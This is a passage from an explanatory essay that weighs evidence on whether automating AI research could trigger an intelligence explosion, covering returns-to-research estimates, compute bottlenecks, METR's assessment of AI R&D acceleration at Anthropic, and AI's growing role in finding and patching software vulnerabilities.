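Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If efficiency grew at a steady rate over that period, research effort, L, must have grown just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Under the equation, r then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The most relevant result available to Forethought came from image recognition. The research group Epoch AI found that training efficiency in that field had doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

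Forethought adjusted figures like these twice. It first raised them to a best guess of 1 to 4, because they leave out new capabilities and the improvements that developers make after the main training run. It then cut this to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers had more compute every year during the period measured, and that may explain some of the gains. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of producing acceleration by itself, if people do nothing to slow it.

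The adjustments affect the estimate more than the measurements do. Forethought chose the size of the upward adjustments by judgement, and each could be as large as a factor of two. Counting researchers ignores changes in how good they are. The image-recognition figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

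Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to fix this last problem by giving most weight to the falling cost of running language models. By this measure efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing one growth rate by the other (using logarithms) gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli's paper sets this beside earlier estimates:

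| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all except one of the ranges include values on both sides of it.

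Tadepalli also objects to the single equation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and also to take over new tasks fast enough. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough because the tasks left to people would limit progress. If AI only took over new tasks, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more work.

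Tadepalli measures the spread to new tasks by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling automates an estimated 60% of the research work that people still do. These figures give returns of 3.45, well above the required 1, so the cost of running AI looks like the tighter constraint. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

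Davidson and colleagues are more confident about hardware. They think r is comfortably above 1 for chip design, and even higher once robots can build chip factories. They put the chance of acceleration at about 90% if all three loops are running. But factories take time to build, and an owner who needed them could not reach superintelligence inside one laboratory.

### When labour has to wait for compute

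A thousand new researchers with no computers to test their ideas on would not speed up a laboratory much. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Let K be the compute for experiments and L the research labour, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight,

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is one half, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (½/K + ½/L). With K still at 1, ten times the labour raises output to 1.8 and a hundred times the labour raises it to 1.98, but output never more than doubles, however much labour is added.

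| Labour | Output if σ = ½ | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

This would break the feedback loop. Once output stops rising with labour, the growth rate of A depends only on how hard new ideas are to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A then takes twice as long as the one before. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that for any σ below 1, an explosion on fixed compute would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advanced. If they did, a constant human staff could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

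They tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

But the largest models also grew enormously, and so did the experiments needed to improve them. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

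The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for an analysis of how companies chose that number. The more hopeful estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

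The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If software becomes ten times more efficient, a company can repeat last year's experiments with a tenth of the computing power. But if it uses the gain to make its best model effectively ten times larger, a full-scale test takes as much computing power as before.

Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. It also expects automated researchers to waste less compute by catching bugs before experiments start and stopping experiments as soon as the result is clear. These savings would help, but a fixed saving raises the number of useful experiments only once. To keep the feedback loop going, AI would have to get steadily better at learning from small tests.

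### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Whitfill, Wu and a larger group of economists later asked how close AI was to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue with no growth in human labour or compute. They trace the effect of an improvement around the self-improvement loop, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

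1. Efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so a doubling of effort brings about one doubling of efficiency.
2. Past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must therefore roughly double research effort. This works out at about 15% more research for each point.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure the researchers think was very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% a point, which is less than 15%.

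The gap disappears under another estimate the paper lists, that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. With that figure in the first step and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% is enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each doubling of it produces a smaller gain in efficiency, and the threshold rises.

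Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to keep increasing, as it has so far. In a note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress also would not establish whether the self-improvement loop has become self-amplifying. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the loop remains weak.

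Automated research could also stall because AI may be making the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the higher ones, however many hours it works. METR found this pattern when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people continued to make progress. The news site The Decoder pointed out that the test did not include several stronger models released soon afterwards. More capable models can find harder improvements, so whether the self-improvement loop continues depends on whether each generation finds enough of them to build a more capable successor.

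### Research that improves only what it can score

The argument so far has treated capability as a single quantity, which *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues is a mistake. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed accepts that AI may fully automate AI research, but doubts that a data centre cut off from the economy would then quickly produce superintelligence in every field. Reed expects it to produce AI that scores extremely well on the tests available there.

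Reed starts from the claim that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Programmers have left an enormous public record of their actual work, and a computer can check much of it. For most other jobs, the written record consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. One company that builds practice tasks for AI says an engineer spends a week on each task to correct a single weakness in a leading model.

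Reed considers three ways around the problem:

- **Learning more from less data.** This would not help where the relevant data does not exist. Nobody has a large record of the steps involved in closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group.
- **Simulation.** AI researchers could not tell whether a simulated task resembled the real one. Even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some information, such as what customers will want, does not exist anywhere until people act.
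- **Learning on the job.** An AI could leave the data centre knowing little about business or war and pick them up quickly. But to design a good general learning method, Reed argues, researchers need a wide range of real problems to test it on.

If Reed is right, superintelligence would come through years of using AI in ordinary firms. Companies and governments would change during those years, so the assumption that the rest of the world stays the same would be wrong, but for a different reason from the one its critics usually give.

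Cunningham and colleagues partly agree. In their model, the research loop needs only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms, and these could accelerate while broader abilities lag. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software alongside slow progress in messier work. But they also think narrow progress could lead to broader abilities. For example, a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help in almost any field.

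Assuming an AGI also weakens Reed's objection, because Reed is writing about systems that have automated AI research but may be poor at much else. An AGI is by definition already skilled at those other jobs, so somebody must have solved much of the data problem before the scenario begins. A large AGI workforce could also build practice tasks. If each task takes an engineer a week, 6,000 AGI workers could build 6,000 a week, although they would still need to know what success looks like in the real world.

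AI could gain real-world experience quickly. If a company placed 10,000 copies of an AI in different jobs for a week and pooled what they learned, it would collect nearly 200 years of work experience. It would still have to wait for outcomes that take time, such as whether a new business survives or a drug helps patients. Reed's argument about how soon AI would far exceed the best people is therefore more convincing for executives and generals than for programmers. The abilities that are easiest to score may be enough for an owner who wants better AI or more secure software.

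### Automating the current method to its end

AI could also take over all the work of building AI and still not get far beyond human level. Today's language models acquire most of their deeper skills in training. After that, a model can take notes and reason quickly, but it reasons with the skills it already has. Adding a new skill may require training the next model.

If a model could run the whole process of building its next version without human help, that would be full recursive self-improvement, but each generation might still take months. A human researcher who spends those months on a hard problem keeps learning from it, and each insight makes the next one possible. A model that thinks 200 times as fast but cannot learn this way might finish all the routine research quickly and then make little headway on the rest. Progress would slow further once companies could no longer increase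 their compute as fast as before, because many recent advances have depended on larger experiments.

A system this good at research might well find a better way to learn, since the search for new methods is part of AI research. If it could not do that part, it would have automated perhaps 98% of the research and left the hardest 2% to people. Finding a better way to learn could restart rapid progress at any time, but the growth model is little help in predicting when, because its equation describes a steady stream of improvements. A new way to learn might take one year or twenty to find.

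## How much AI research AI does in 2026

By the middle of 2026, models well short of AGI were writing most of Anthropic's code, running experiments and leading some of its research. Developers already use these weaker systems to build stronger AI, so the claim that people who had an AGI would do the same no longer rests on prediction alone. It is harder to establish how much the models speed up the work. A company can count lines of code exactly, but more code does not necessarily mean better AI, and outsiders can check little of the evidence about the pace of progress.

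### Lines of code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase that May. Before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In October, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported, citing a securities filing, that Claude's share had passed 90% and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

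Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may reflect different definitions. The 80% figure covers only merged code, while Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. People didn't write all of the remaining 20% of merged code either, since it includes lines that software generated automatically.

Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. A company that had to pay for those four years might have left the errors unfixed, so counting the four years as labour saved would exaggerate the benefit.

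Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times the code implies for research. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and found that Anthropic's researchers would be more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. As a rough illustration, if code and all other research work matter equally, and output is the square root of one multiplied by the other, then eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and only about equal to it by mid-2026.

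### What staff estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found this estimate plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked what the exact survey question was and how long respondents had spent answering it. It also urged Anthropic to say so if the company had put little effort into the survey. METR (2026) similarly criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and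 Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. A controlled trial should be more reliable, and METR ran one between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. METR began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore missed the people most likely to benefit, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how long each task had taken.

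The 2025 slowdown result is therefore out of date for current tools, and no equally careful trial has replaced it. The result is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own speed.

### Tasks with a score

Scored tasks don't rely on self-assessment. Anthropic's standard test measures how much a model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

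The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result does not mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code. Within a year, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it. But the task comes with a fixed goal and an automatic check, while researchers often have to choose the goal themselves.

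In a more open-ended project, published by Anthropic in April 2026, agents running on Claude investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%. For example, if the two scores had been 60 and 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

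The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour. Two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. This makes the comparison a poor test of who is the better researcher, but a company deciding how to staff a project may care more about the price. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

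Anthropic also tested whether Claude could judge what to do next. It searched real research sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and found 129. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It preferred the ideas of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

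The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. A model that improves on researchers' bad choices can still be very useful, provided somebody can tell when its idea is better than theirs.

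### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This measure is more relevant than a count of code because leading work includes deciding how to do it. But Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they might be too generous about what counts as leading.

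We also can't infer from this share how much faster the research went. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35 times. If Claude mostly did extra projects that nobody would otherwise have started, the important work might be no faster. If Claude also helped with the other 74%, the speedup could be much larger.

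Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this steep trend. Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His projection rests on only a few months of data, and the last parts of the work may be the hardest to automate.

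### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models without charge. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

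METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
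| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made progress at an estimated 1.9 times the old pace, or nearly two years' worth in one year. Mowshowitz reports that one of Anthropic's model reports gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7, and that recent internal models, which the public has not seen, raised it to 1.9. He thinks a sceptic looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate.

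METR offered two explanations for why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the index could fit its models better than theirs. Only the first explanation would weaken the main result.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. If it is right, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

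*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software can grade, and that messier work might have sped up less. It found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could happen soon. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back further acceleration.

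Readers can't check much of this, including the 80% estimate and how METR ruled out bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

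### The August risk report

Anthropic had published its own estimate of the acceleration in a risk report in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used one of Anthropic's leading indicators to calculate that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

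Whether the speedup is slightly under or slightly over twofold matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

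In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

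### OpenAI's loss record and Kaplan's statement

Less than three weeks later, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

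METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the model and its training data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

Unlike benchmark scores, loss remains informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. With OpenAI's record, the evidence of acceleration also no longer comes from Anthropic alone. But OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and a model can get better at predicting code without improving as much at other things. Loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that capabilities improve seven times as fast, and we can't tell from the curve alone whether AI, better data or larger training runs caused the change. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche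 of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. By the 6ND rule, 10^26 operations is about enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens.

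Kaplan's account fits METR's finding that training compute did not drive the acceleration. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a laboratory can use modest amounts of compute to train the models it sells and far more on experiments to improve its algorithms.

### From twice the pace to superintelligence

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

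1. Capabilities depend on software efficiency and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to more than double its pace for the total to double. Suppose each used to contribute half of progress. Software must then improve three times as fast, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. If software used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
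2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and output is again the square root of one multiplied by the other, labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain. This gives a range of four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the uplift after several months of this is ten.

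Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold. With a tenfold uplift, each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Cotra stresses that this is much more than having ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Better AI should speed researchers up further, which would bring still better AI. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A simplified calculation, not Cotra's, shows how this could happen. Suppose the first two years' worth of progress at the old rate doubled the pace, and each further two years' worth doubles it again. From October 2026, at four times the old pace, the next two years' worth takes six months. The two years' worth after that takes three months, and the two after that takes six weeks. By early September 2027, Anthropic would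 have made another six years' worth of progress.

Like Solomonoff's model, the calculation would fail once a round became shorter than a training run. It also treats a single doubling as the start of a regular pattern. And nobody knows whether six years' worth of progress at the old rate would be enough for superintelligence.

### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

Cotra's numbers are sensitive to the benchmark result. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, which is the figure METR gets when it includes all developers, the first step requires software to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives a labour uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2 instead of 6 to 9. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative, because Anthropic's models increasingly score close to full marks.

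Revenue, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, has also been growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic made up more of the total, average growth would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

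Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in compute for experiments is also a likely cause of the faster research. METR ruled out training compute as a cause, but not experimental compute. If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's second step needs a much smaller rise in labour. Labour has to rise 6.25-fold to make software improve 2.5 times as fast with no unusual growth in experimental compute, but a 2.5-fold rise is enough if experimental compute has also risen to 2.5 times its old trend. A company can't double its chips as easily as it can start more copies of a model, so an acceleration that came partly from chips would be less likely to compound.

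Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He still accepts them as evidence about the automation of AI research, but doesn't think they show that this research would lead to superintelligence. He and Reed both argue that AI that outperforms every AI researcher might still lack the data to outperform experts in other fields. Tadepalli says the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, used METR's findings in a forecast that gives a 35–65% chance of AI matching or exceeding top human experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027. Someone who already expected progress to stall after AI surpasses AI researchers but before it reaches that level would have no reason to change their mind based on METR's data.

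Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It supplied the data and controlled what METR could publish. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay more for a company whose products are improving twice as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. But Anthropic might also have preferred to look slow, because its chief executive had just called for slower progress, and METR thought the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. People close to METR had also expected a smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

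Human review could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported in June that checking code had become a new bottleneck as its staff produced more of it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same pattern in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made programmers more productive, but not all of the gain reached finished software. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

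Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, implies that if AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and leaves the last tenth as it was, the whole job goes at most ten times as fast. Cotra's tenfold uplift can therefore be right only if the tasks that AI does not speed up, including review, took up less than a tenth of researchers' time to begin with. Anthropic already uses Claude to review code as well as write it, and estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

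Forecasters who have followed these developments still disagree, though less than they once did. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put the probability at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

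## How AGI would spread to cybersecurity and defence

A company that uses AI to speed up its research can have the same model search its network for ways in. Rivals and governments can do the same. Security would therefore be one of the first uses of an AGI, and by 2026 people were already using weaker systems for a lot of security work.

### Why security is an early use

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as read another customer's files. Security researchers find vulnerabilities by reading the code, working out what it does in cases the programmer overlooked, and testing their suspicions. Programmers need the same skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according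 to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Training a model to be a better automated researcher will therefore probably make it a better hacker too.

Like AI research, security work suits AI because a computer can often check the result. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long those tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. The newer estimate implies that the length grows nearly sixfold a year, compared with less than threefold under the older one.

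Attackers and defenders can use the same model. A bank's staff can use it to find and repair flaws in the bank's software, but a thief can use it to find the same flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicts in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that hostile groups will work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, though it does not expect AI to change what they want.

Firms face a simpler choice over cybersecurity than over AI research. A firm that searches its own code for flaws benefits whatever its rivals do, because criminals may be searching the same code. In the earlier example of two rival firms, by contrast, each would hold back from dangerous research if it were sure the other would too.

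Governments have similar reasons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states put their own strength first because no higher authority protects them. (Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.) They think a voluntary agreement to stop developing AI once it can hack would fail, because militaries want that ability. Drexler points out that states can also use many nominally defensive systems to attack. One state's precautions can therefore alarm its neighbours into arming themselves, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. For example, if a government collects newly discovered software flaws, its rivals may be unable to tell whether it plans to repair or exploit them.

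### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public. The participants maintain software that much of the internet depends on, and the aim was to let them repair it before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

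Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. A flaw in one of these projects goes through five steps, and far fewer flaws had completed the later ones:

1. The model searches the code. It reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical.
2. A security firm, or sometimes Anthropic, reproduces the flaw and reassesses how serious it is. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had thought.
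3. Anthropic or the security firm checks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws, with another 827 confirmed and waiting.
4. The maintainers write and release a patch. This took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and they had patched 75 of the 530.
5. Users install the patch. Until they do, the flaw remains open on their machines.

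AI did most of the first step and made it much faster. It can help with the next three, for example by drafting a patch, but their speed still depends on people. A maintainer has to be confident that a patch fixes the problem without breaking the many programs that rely on the code. Maintainers were also receiving large numbers of poor bug reports that other people had written with AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

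Companies can patch their own code faster because they do not have to wait for volunteers or go through the disclosure process. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low number of patches, and wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. In its defence, Anthropic said that the software industry normally keeps a new vulnerability secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. Most of the 90 days remained, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But it accepted that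 it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

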